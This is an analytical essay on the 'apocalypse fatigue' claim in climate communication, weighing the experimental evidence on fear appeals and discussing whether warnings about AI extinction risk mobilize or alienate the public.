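# Apocalypse fatigue: the climate-communication claim and its application to warnings about AI

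## What the claim says and where it came from

Apocalypse fatigue is the claim that repeated warnings of catastrophe make the public less attentive, less inclined to believe the warnings, or less willing to act on them. Writers on climate change first made the claim to explain why two decades of alarm about global warming had produced so little public demand for action. People who warn that AI could kill everyone now argue over it because their plans also depend on the public. Each new warning may lose them support if the claim is true, but going quiet would be a serious mistake if it is false.

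Human extinction caused by AI would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Campaigners against such a risk usually want mobilization from the public, meaning political action such as signing petitions, contacting representatives, protesting or voting on the issue. Belief alone doesn't produce mobilization. A person can be quite sure a danger is real and still never mention it when a pollster asks for the country's most serious problems. The danger then has low salience, which means it ranks low among the problems people think important.

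### The 2009 essay

Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who ran an environmental think tank called the Breakthrough Institute, named the idea in "Apocalypse Fatigue: Losing the Public on Climate Change". The magazine Yale Environment 360 published the essay in November 2009, and Common Dreams (2009) reprinted it. Three days before the essay appeared, the journal *Science* ran a news story, *Amid Worrisome Signs of Warming, ‘Climate Fatigue’ Sets In* (2009), about the worry that constant dire warnings were eroding American concern.

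The essay starts from a Pew Research Center poll. Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who said the earth was warming fell from 71% to 56%, and the share who thought humans were causing it fell from 47% to 36%. (Pew's own report on its 1,500 interviews, *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009), gives 57% rather than 56%.) Andrew Kohut, who conducted the survey, mostly blamed the recession. Nordhaus and Shellenberger replied that the decline began before the financial crisis. Belief in warming had already fallen from 79% to 71% between July 2006 and April 2008, and the share of people who told Gallup that news about it was exaggerated had risen from 30% to 35% in the two years to March 2008.

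Their own explanation has two parts, both from political psychology. One is low threat salience, a weak sense of imminent danger. (This differs from an issue's salience in a poll, though it presumably influences it.) Climate change is remote in time and space, and it lacks an enemy who intends harm, since coal executives are motivated by money.

The other part is system justification, a psychological need to see the existing social order as fair, legitimate and desirable, which even people who do badly under that order can feel. Calls for economic sacrifice and a different way of life conflict with this need. Here the essay relies on the psychologist John Jost. *System Justification, the Denial of Global Warming, and the Possibility of “System-Sanctioned Change”* (Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith, 2010) found that people with stronger system-justifying tendencies deny environmental problems more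 and are less committed to acting on them. In *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*, an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers explain that they measured the tendency by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as that the American political system generally operates as it should. The finding shows which people are more likely to deny environmental problems, but the essay's argument also requires that louder warnings push those people further into denial.

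Nordhaus and Shellenberger argue that most Americans feel too little threat from climate change to pay attention. Advocates respond with louder warnings, which prompt people to defend the existing order. This polarizes the public, and advocates lose "a conservative or moderate for every liberal they recruit". It also creates doubt, because people who hear that science demands a new way of life conclude that something must be wrong with the science. Nordhaus and Shellenberger think these doubters have a point, because some advocates had gone well beyond the consensus of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

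They do not say this of every catastrophe. Apocalyptic threats fail to become a priority, on their account, under four conditions:

1. the effects lie far in the future;
2. people find the threat hard to picture;
3. it arises from everyday activities;
4. no external, hostile source stands behind it.

Anyone who carries the lesson over to another danger has to check whether the conditions hold there too.

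Later users of the phrase tend to miss two of the essay's points. The first is that public opinion on global warming had been "remarkably stable" over the better part of two decades. Roughly two-thirds of Americans had consistently said that warming was happening, and about as many had supported government action since 1989. These levels held through periods of heavy media coverage and of neglect, and under both Clinton and Bush. The second is that Americans didn't care much about the issue. Only 35% to 40% worried "a great deal", and almost nobody named warming when pollsters asked an open-ended question about the country's most serious problems. Pew reports that in January 2009 it came last among 20 priorities for the president and Congress.

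The mechanism in the argument is inattention and backlash. The argument does not require warnings to become less effective with repetition. The word "fatigue" appears in the title but not in the text, and it is hard to see how an audience that had barely paid attention to the warnings could be tired of them.

The evidence is not very good, even for the backlash. If alarm had been winning over liberals while losing conservatives, belief should have risen on the left. In Pew's figures it fell by 22 points among independents, 14 among Republicans and 8 among Democrats. Pew's follow-up, *Searching For Clues in the Global Warming Puzzle* (2009), found no single cause and suggested the economy and perhaps a cool summer. It also pointed out that 38% had called the news exaggerated in 2004, which makes the essay's starting point of 30% in 2006 look like a low and the later rise look partly like a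 return to normal. Jon Krosnick of Stanford, whose own surveys had put belief in warming at around 80% since 1997, called Pew's drop "implausible", according to the *Washington Examiner*. The essay also doesn't measure who had heard alarming messages. Its causal explanation is plausible, but other pollsters had trouble finding the trend it is meant to explain.

### Stoknes and the wearing-out version

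People connected the phrase with public weariness almost at once. By 7 December 2009, the Breakthrough Institute's page on the essay quoted a *Christian Science Monitor* article in which experts reasoned that fatigue had set in after years of warnings and slow treaty talks. Per Espen Stoknes, a Norwegian psychologist and economist, did the most to establish this meaning. In *Rethinking climate communications and the ‘psychological climate paradox’* (2014), he suggested that activists and journalists may have used up people's emotional capacity to respond to doom. He called this "apocalypse fatigue" and cited Nordhaus and Shellenberger for the term, though they had described something else.

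He also set out to explain why public concern has declined, above all in wealthy countries, while the science has grown more certain. He calls this the "psychological climate paradox." In a 2015 podcast interview published by *You Are Not So Smart*, he dated the decline from 1989. Nordhaus and Shellenberger, by contrast, had found that American opinion stayed flat over nearly the same years.

Stoknes reached a large audience with a book, *What We Think About When We Try Not To Think About Global Warming* (2015), and then with a TED talk, *How to transform apocalypse fatigue into action on global warming* (2017). Both describe five inner defences against climate news and a remedy for each. The table uses the talk's version.

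| Defence | How it works | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The news is about Arctic ice and the year 2100, so nearer worries win | Social: let people see what friends and neighbours do, as with rooftop solar panels |
| Doom | Talk of disaster, cost and sacrifice frightens people, who then avoid the subject | Supportive: present climate as a matter of health, safety, jobs and new technology |
| Dissonance | People who know the facts but still drive, fly and eat beef ease the discomfort by playing down what they know | Simple: make the climate-friendly choice the default, or cut food waste with smaller buffet plates |
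| Denial | People live as if they did not know, which gives them refuge from fear and guilt | Signals: give people regular feedback on the progress they are making |
| Identity | People with conservative values distrust a science that seems to call for bigger government | Stories: tell of where we want to go and of people already making the change |

Fatigue is part of the doom defence, and Stoknes gives more than one account of how it arises. In the podcast interview, he says that people first become habituated, having heard that the end is nigh so often that the message stops registering. Those who still feel fear or guilt after that become passive and learn to avoid both the message and the messenger. In the TED talk, he puts the same idea more bluntly, describing audiences as "getting numb from too much collapse porn".

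Elsewhere he attributes the problem to a lack of practical solutions. In *Five ways to climate action* (2015), he writes that without them, helplessness grows and the fear message backfires. He told Resilience (2015) that people do care but see no effective solution, feel helpless, and so push the issue away and give it little priority. On this account, they lack efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that they can take it.

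Stoknes's best-known rule of thumb is to use three positive or supportive framings for every threat. In his talk he credits the ratio to "psychology" and names no study. The climate activist Greta Thunberg's success is hard to reconcile with his advice, since she became famous on stark facts and moral demands. She has written that by his advice her approach "wasn't supposed to work". Stoknes answered, in a later interview that *Positive News* republished, that facts fail only when they come alone, and that Thunberg also shows young people what they can do. That is a fair reply, but it shifts his emphasis from how much doom a message contains to whether it shows people they can act effectively, which a speaker could do without cutting the doom.

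In the talk, Stoknes supports the habituation claim with one figure, saying that after 30 years of frightening communication, more than 80% of media articles still use disaster framings. The figure comes from a study at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Painter's *Climate Change in the Media* (2013), which Stoknes had cited in his 2014 paper. Painter and his colleagues read about 350 articles from three newspapers in each of six countries (Australia, France, India, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States). The articles covered two IPCC reports from 2007, a third on extreme weather from 2012, and the melting of Arctic sea ice. The sample is therefore much narrower than "media articles", since it includes only newspaper coverage of a few alarming topics over about five years. Stoknes was more careful in an interview with VICE, where he applied the figure to newspaper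 articles on IPCC reports.

The coding was also generous. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the team counted any mention of rising seas, more floods, food shortages or displaced populations as a "disaster or implicit risk" narrative, and found one in 82% of the articles. A frame counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the piece, by the definition in *Disaster Averted?*, the Reuters Institute's follow-up on television. Only 44% of the articles had the disaster frame in the headline or first few lines. Nearly 80% contained the uncertainty frame, so most articles that mentioned disaster also expressed doubt. These points don't make the 82% figure wrong, but it measures what newspapers printed, not whether readers became habituated.

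### Four claims under one name

By 2017, the label covered at least four different claims. Inattention means people accept the warning but give it low priority. This is half of the 2009 essay and most of what Stoknes calls distance. Backlash means the warning makes people doubt the message or the messenger. This is the other half of the essay and also appears in Stoknes's identity defence. Numbing means each repetition produces a weaker response than the one before. Helplessness means people believe the warning but conclude that nothing they do would matter. Stoknes's doom defence combines numbing and helplessness.

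A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how the claims differ. In the first year, a pollster asks everyone in a town of 1,000 people five questions. The town then hears the same warning every month for five years, and she asks the questions again. Each row after the first gives the answers she would get the second time if exactly one of the claims were true.

| | Believe the warning | Name it as a top problem | Felt alarmed by the latest warning | Think action would help | Took political action this year |
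|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 600 | 50 | 300 | 300 | 40 |
| Inattention | 600 | 50 | 300 | 300 | 40 |
| Backlash | 450 | 40 | 225 | 225 | 20 |
| Numbing | 600 | 40 | 100 | 300 | 20 |
| Helplessness | 600 | 40 | 300 | 100 | 20 |

A researcher who counted only political action could not tell backlash, numbing and helplessness apart. If she asked only about belief, as the headline question in Pew's 2009 poll did, she would detect backlash but miss numbing and helplessness. To detect numbing, she would have to ask the same people how they felt after one warning and again after later ones, which ordinary opinion polls rarely do. Inattention involves no decline, because the warning never took hold. "Fatigue" is therefore strictly the wrong word for it, although Nordhaus and Shellenberger described inattention for most of the two decades they covered.

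Real populations will show a mix of these. Stoknes's own chain from helplessness to low priority combines several, and climate researchers later tested some of its links separately. The practical advice still differs from row to row. A campaign facing backlash might try other messengers or a quieter tone, and one facing numbing might warn less often. If the problem is helplessness, the campaign can keep the warning as it is and add something people can do. A campaign in the inattentive town would gain nothing by going quiet.

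## What climate research found when it tested the claim

### Belief after 2009

Nordhaus and Shellenberger were right that belief in global warming began to fall before the financial crisis. A Pew release reproduced in beSpacific's *American Public Skeptical on Evidence of Global Warming* puts belief at 77% in 2006 and 2007. It fell 20 points by October 2009, but 14 of those points were lost after April 2008. The recession had started in December 2007, so even the first six-point drop doesn't clearly predate the downturn.

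Kohut's recession explanation depended on inattention. In remarks reprinted in Discover's *Pew Poll*, he said that when people focus on other things, they forget environmental issues and come to see them as less serious. That fits another result from the Pew Research Center survey, a fall from 44% to 35% in the share who called warming a very serious problem. It fits the headline number less well, because losing a job gives people a good reason to worry less about the climate but no evidence about the temperature record.

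If years of alarm had been wearing down belief in global warming, the share of Americans who thought claims about it were exaggerated should have risen steadily. That share was 31% in 1997 and 48% in 2010, according to Gallup polls cited in Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*. In the years between, Gallup put the figure at 38% in 2004, 30% in 2006 and 35% in 2008. The share was therefore about the same in 2006 as in 1997, and then rose 18 points in four years.

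Belief later recovered. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that about 72% of Americans think climate change is occurring. Pew asked a different question, so the near match with its 71% in April 2008 means little, but another 15 years of warnings didn't push belief below its 2009 low. This counts against any version of backlash in which repeated alarm steadily destroys belief, but not against numbing or helplessness, which questions about belief don't measure.

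### Do dire messages create doubters?

The best-known experiments on backlash are in Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Their idea, which is related to system justification, is that many people deeply believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News of catastrophe threatens that belief, and they can protect it by deciding that the news is false.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment in which researchers measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world. Some students got a dire message that offered solutions, and others got one that offered none. Among strong believers in a just world, the message without solutions increased scepticism about climate change and the message with solutions reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world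 showed neither effect.

The second experiment manipulated participants' belief in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of 45 online participants unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. Those given the just-world sentences ended up 29% more sceptical and 21% less willing to cut their carbon footprint.

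In this work, dire messages backfired when they offered no solution. This is narrower than the claim that dire messages backfire in general. Both messages in the first experiment were dire, and the one that offered a solution reduced scepticism.

The samples were also very small. The 97 students were divided between two messages and then by strength of belief, leaving about two dozen in each group. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called the original studies underpowered (too small to detect the effect reliably) and proposed replications with 6,860 participants. The finding is a poor basis for a communication strategy because the people who made it say it needs reassessing.

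Evidence that fear works can be just as fragile. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change could raise young adults' sense of risk and their intention to take part in activism. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. The main effects did not reappear, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

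### Fear with and without a remedy

The missing solution in Feinberg and Willer's experiment fits into an older theory, the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. The theory concerns fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by showing them a threat. According to the model, a person who receives a fear appeal makes two judgements in turn.

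In the model, a person first judges how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they give the message no further thought. If it seems real, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could take it (self-efficacy). People who believe both take the action, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls danger control. People who doubt either one go into fear control, where they manage their fear instead of the danger, perhaps by avoiding the subject or turning on whoever raised it.

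Suppose a local group sends residents this (invented) message: "Within ten years, summer heat will kill hundreds of people in this city, and anyone over 65 without air conditioning is at risk." A 70-year-old tenant who believes the message would be afraid but have no instructions to follow. The group could add two sentences: "Street trees and cooling centres prevent deaths like these. The council votes on both next Tuesday, and you can write to your councillor from this page in two minutes." The first sentence supplies response efficacy and the second supplies self-efficacy. Under the model, the tenant is more likely to write to the councillor after reading the longer version, and less likely to put the threat out of mind.

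A third version might say that the council has ignored every petition so far. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, call this negative efficacy information. They distinguish it from silence about solutions, because readers who are told nothing rely on what they already believe.

The model has a strong form, in which fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, and a weak form, in which they merely work less well. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested both by pooling 127 articles with 248 independent samples and 27,372 participants. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Efficacy statements made the appeals more effective, as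 the weak form predicts. The strong form failed, because Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no sign that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones.

Bigsby and Albarracín later looked at efficacy more closely, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. They drew heavily on the same studies, so their analysis is a refinement rather than an independent check. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action was effective. Telling people they were able to do it made no difference, and, more surprisingly, neither did casting doubt on the action. That last result does not fit well with the helplessness claim, under which a warning paired with a reason for despair ought to be the worst case.

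The finding of no backfire describes averages, and some individual studies did find a backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Evidence on behaviour is also often thin. Only one of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, measured behaviour, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

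A larger obstacle to applying these results to climate change is that a fear appeal, as Tannenbaum and colleagues define it, warns of harm that will befall individuals who don't follow its recommendations. A tetanus shot protects the person who gets it whatever the neighbours do, but eating less beef won't protect anyone from a warming planet unless many other people act too, so response efficacy depends on believing that they will. Fear appeals also worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, and most climate action has to be repeated. So although the average effect of 0.29 is good evidence that frightening people isn't self-defeating in general, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a climate campaign.

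### One doom message, four outcomes

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a doom message about climate change in an experiment large enough to detect small effects. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions proposed by other researchers or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The doom group read that people who feared only starving polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text included pictures, and participants rated their emotions before and after reading it.

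Everyone then faced the same four tests.

| Outcome | What participants did | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Said whether they would post a tip about cutting meat and dairy | Up 12.1%, the largest gain of the 11 interventions |
| Belief | Rated the accuracy of four statements about climate change from 0 to 100 | No clear loss on average |
| Policy support | Rated nine policies, such as carbon taxes, from 0 to 100 | No clear loss on average, but a drop among people with low to moderate belief |
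| Tree planting | Searched up to eight pages of numbers for a given pattern, earning one real tree per page | Down |

The same text was the best of the 11 for sharing but among the worst by another measure. The sharing result is solid. The team put a 94% probability on the true figure lying between 9.8% and 14.6%, and the result held even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But agreeing to share a post takes almost no effort. For comparison, the best intervention for belief, which used recent local disasters to make climate change feel closer to home, added 2.3 points. The best for policy support, writing a letter to a child who would read it decades later, added 2.6.

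The drop in policy support is the best experimental evidence for backlash, and it appeared among people who weren't convinced to begin with, as the 2009 essay would lead one to expect. The evidence is limited because these people were probably a minority, since belief averaged 85.7 out of 100 across the sample. It is also limited because the team didn't ask participants about their beliefs beforehand, but estimated them from later answers, adjusting for the effect of the intervention. Doubters don't seem to react against every climate message. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) reports follow-up studies in which some other interventions worked without backfiring, in national samples that included climate change deniers.

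The drop in tree planting after the doom message is weak evidence that doom makes people give up. Three other interventions also reduced planting, and two of them, the letter to a child and an appeal to work together, contained little doom. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the doom message may have made planting a few trees seem futile against such a large problem. But all four interventions took a long time to complete, and people who had already spent several minutes on a writing exercise or a long text may have had less patience left for pages of numbers. Some of the negative effects remained when the team adjusted for time, so impatience can't be the whole explanation.

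### Hope is no safer bet

None of those four outcomes is mobilization. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring it, testing 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. Participants could sign petitions, donate money and write letters to their representatives, which the researchers delivered. In the control group, 65% said they would attend a climate march, but only 22% signed up for a climate group's newsletter and 19% reported signing a petition. That gap is roughly what the inattention claim describes, but people also generally promise more than they do.

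The most consistently effective intervention described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised public advocacy, such as joining groups and sharing videos, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. An intervention that combined frightening facts with injustice and a remedy did less well. Goldwert and colleagues conclude from follow-up experiments that efficacy and positive emotion each contributed to the effect. This is about the best support that Stoknes's advice has received.

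Other results in the same study support him less. An intervention in the supportive style he recommends, which emphasized economic growth, cleaner air and better health, did no better than the control on any outcome. The most effective intervention for getting people to write to their representatives presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and protecting nature as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the control group's 41% to about 47%. That message contains a threat, but it appeals to people's attachment to the existing order, which ordinary warnings offend, according to the 2009 essay.

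Critics of hopeful messages usually object that good news lets people relax. Some results from the 63-country study are consistent with that objection. The appeal to work together reduced sharing by up to 12% among the firmest doubters. Showing people how many others in their country already regard climate change as an emergency did not increase belief, policy support or sharing, and it reduced tree planting. The effect on tree planting turned positive once the researchers accounted for time, so it is weak evidence of complacency. Still, hopeful messages, like bleak ones, can fail and occasionally do harm.

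### Why single exposures say so little about fatigue

The climate experiments above showed each person one message, once, usually for about five minutes. Numbing is a claim about how people's responses change over a series of warnings. Participants had been hearing about climate change for years, so an experiment that compares a warning with a page of Dickens measures only one response, far into that series. It can show that people still respond, but not whether they respond less than they did to the previous warning or to one in 1990.

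The doom text was better than ten other interventions at getting people to share something, so audiences had not gone completely numb by 2022, though they may have been partly numb.

Longer follow-ups alone would not show whether warnings lose force with repetition. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and found no remaining differences between the groups, but only about a quarter replied, too few to detect effects of the expected size. Even if everyone had replied, the researchers would have learned only how fast the effect of one message fades. That effect could fade quickly each time and still be just as strong when people hear the message again. The study did find fatigue with being asked to do things, which matters to campaigners but is different from fatigue with warnings. The later a request came in the survey, the fewer people acted on it.

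Goldwert and colleagues call for research on repeated exposure. A direct test of numbing would randomly assign people to receive one, five or twenty warnings over several months, then give everyone the same final warning and compare how alarmed they felt and what they did. Opinion polls are a poor substitute because the whole country hears more warnings over the years, while the economy, the weather and the party in power also change.

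## The dispute over applying the claim to AI

Some people who want action on AI risk think campaigners should stop leading with extinction messages, meaning public messages whose main point is that AI could kill everyone. Their argument, when they base it on climate change, goes like this:

1. Extinction messages about AI resemble climate doom messages.
2. Climate doom messages demobilized people.
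3. So AI campaigners should lead with something else.

The evidence for the second premise is weak, because the climate experiments had mixed results and tested single messages. The conclusion also assumes, without support from the premises, that some other message would do better and that the people it mobilizes would end up pressing for policies that reduce the risk of extinction. A campaign about chatbots in schools, for example, could draw large protests without reducing that risk.

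A climate campaigner's 2026 essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, comes close to making the argument in this form. Its author recalls that climate advocates relied on facts and fear and got "a lot of denial and helplessness" in return. AI safety advocates seem to the author to be repeating the mistake by leading with bioweapons, coups and cyberattacks. The essay cites an Anthropic survey of public worries about AI in which job loss came first, at 64%, and rogue AI last, at 27%. The author's first-hand testimony has some value as evidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of fear from whatever else held climate action back.

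The same essay warns that tying catastrophe to a threshold or date can backfire, for reasons that have little to do with fear. Climate advocates let the public come to see the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C as a point of no return. When 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that all was not lost. AI campaigners who give the public a date for the end of the world take a similar risk. If the date passes without catastrophe, backlash is likely, even among people who weren't tired of hearing about AI.

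A milder conclusion also fits Stoknes's advice: keeping the warnings and adding more stories about futures in which AI goes well, with diseases cured and a good tutor for every child. Climate research only partly supports this, since accounts of successful campaigns moved people more than promises of growth and better health did. Stories about cured diseases might also persuade people that AI companies should go faster.

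### Three barriers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a more developed case for changing the message, but doesn't base it on climate fatigue. It even lists Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* among the films that successfully mobilized the public. The 2009 essay, as reprinted by Common Dreams, says Gore probably influenced elite opinion a good deal more than public opinion.

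Trippenbach and colleagues observe that three years of prominent warnings since the launch of ChatGPT have not produced mass mobilization. They blame three psychological barriers.

One is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the message that reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", even if it catches their attention at first. (The line is close to the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.)

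Another barrier is poor intuition for exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three, but someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line expects only a 22-fold increase. Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development therefore feel unrealistic. This seems the easiest barrier to get around, since a speaker can say when the danger might arrive, though the audience then has to trust the speaker.

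The last is a lack of personal reference. People engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* supply images of one, but they make the danger look like fiction.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is hard for this account to explain because it dealt with mass death and still affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This may defend the claim about personal reference, but it weakens the claim about death. The film forcefully reminded viewers of death, so such reminders can't be enough to make a message fail.

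The three barriers would make a warning fail the first time someone heard it, so the failure would be inattention or backlash rather than numbing, which depends on repetition. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI.

Their other evidence comes from Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low even at its peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, sent searches for "AI suicide" up sharply. But searches measure curiosity, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that they don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

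### A message test that put extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

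Messages about jobs ranked highest. The three messages about children also scored highly, and did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second-last in most demographic groups. Its best reported rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

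This is decent evidence about the messages' relative appeal. It suggests that a campaign with room for only one line on a leaflet for the general public should write about jobs or children. But the method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to rank the messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all six work.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10 people in 100 would sign a petition without seeing any message. In one town, the jobs message raises that to 40 and the extinction message raises it to 30. In another, the jobs message raises it to 12 and the extinction message lowers it to 6. A forced ranking could look the same in both towns, although the extinction message triples signatures in one and reduces them in the other. Telling the towns apart would require a control group that saw no message, which this test didn't have. So the result does not show that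 extinction messages backfire, or even that they fail to mobilize anyone.

Averages may also be a poor guide for a campaign that needs activists. A message that most people find weak and a few find overwhelming could recruit more volunteers than one that everybody finds fairly compelling. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

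The paper isn't a disinterested test, because the researchers are practitioners with a strategy to recommend. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy organisation. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want governments to reduce it, which removes one suspicion about their motives.

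Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize people over near-term harms from AI, those that people already experience or expect soon, such as job loss or harm to children. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same laws against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this strategy could produce only age limits for chatbots unless campaigners deliberately connect each harm to wider regulation.

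### The case for saying it plainly

Whether that strategy is good enough depends on what one wants governments to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which goes far beyond audits and liability rules.

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy gives three reasons for bluntness. First, other organisations already make a watered-down case in public, even though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, which leaves the candid case for MIRI to make. Second, audiences are "numb to politics as usual" and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, only the full message will motivate measures as drastic as a shutdown. MIRI thinks people have gone numb from too much spin, rather than from too much alarm as Stoknes thought, but the strategy offers no measurements to support this.

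MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them. The public matters because elected politicians want to please voters, but MIRI doesn't invest in protests or grass-roots advocacy. A test of what appeals to the average American is therefore weak evidence of whether MIRI's message works on the people it most wants to reach.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares, who works there, argues that listeners treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious. He describes a dinner at which the boldest thing his companions would tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone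 out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks that modest demands undermine a grave warning. SB 1047, a California bill that by his account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. He asks why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He concedes that both he and his friend could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

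Soares's best evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and emails to celebrities got few replies. The endorsements show that some serious people outside the field can read a blunt argument about extinction without recoiling. But these readers had a whole book to consider, and praising it doesn't show that they were moved to act. Trippenbach and colleagues would add that few people can face this subject and stay effective.

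Campaigners can also accept the psychological claim and keep issuing warnings. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists denial of death and feelings of powerlessness among the obstacles in its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. The page recommends giving people something to do, such as writing a letter or going to a protest. This follows fear-appeal theory's advice to pair a threat with efficacy, but the page gives no evidence for its claim that these actions have a real impact.

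Another argument for candid warnings does not depend on whether they mobilize people. If a speaker believes a danger threatens everyone's life, the public is entitled to know, just as a patient is entitled to a diagnosis that may make them give up. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, the AI campaigners Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the motive. They say people should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chance of doom.

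One reader objected in the comments that people don't normally call silence a lie, and that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. This seems right, and it limits what the duty of candour requires. A campaigner who talks mostly about jobs deceives nobody if they say plainly, when extinction comes up, that it worries them more. But a campaigner who recruits parents to protect children from chatbots, while concealing that the real purpose is to prevent extinction, can reasonably be accused of dishonesty. Candour also rules out exaggerating the risk, so someone who puts it at 10% should give the public that figure rather than predict that everyone will die.

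### Does AI meet the 2009 conditions?

The 2009 essay said that people don't prioritize apocalyptic threats when they are far off, hard to picture, rooted in everyday activities and without a hostile source. AI meets some of these conditions more fully than others, which weakens the first premise of the argument.

The people warning about AI describe a near-term threat. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic insiders have publicly warned that AI could end humanity this decade, whereas climate warnings often concern the year 2100. Listeners may not believe the AI timeline, but a warning about the next ten years concerns their own lives, not just their grandchildren's.

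The comparison with climate holds up best on the point that AI catastrophe is hard to picture. According to Axios, most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, and it takes some imagination to get from there to extinction. The idea that something much smarter than people could be dangerous is easy to grasp, but the steps between today's AI and extinction are harder to picture. People tend to fill them in from films, in which, as PauseAI notes, the hero usually wins.

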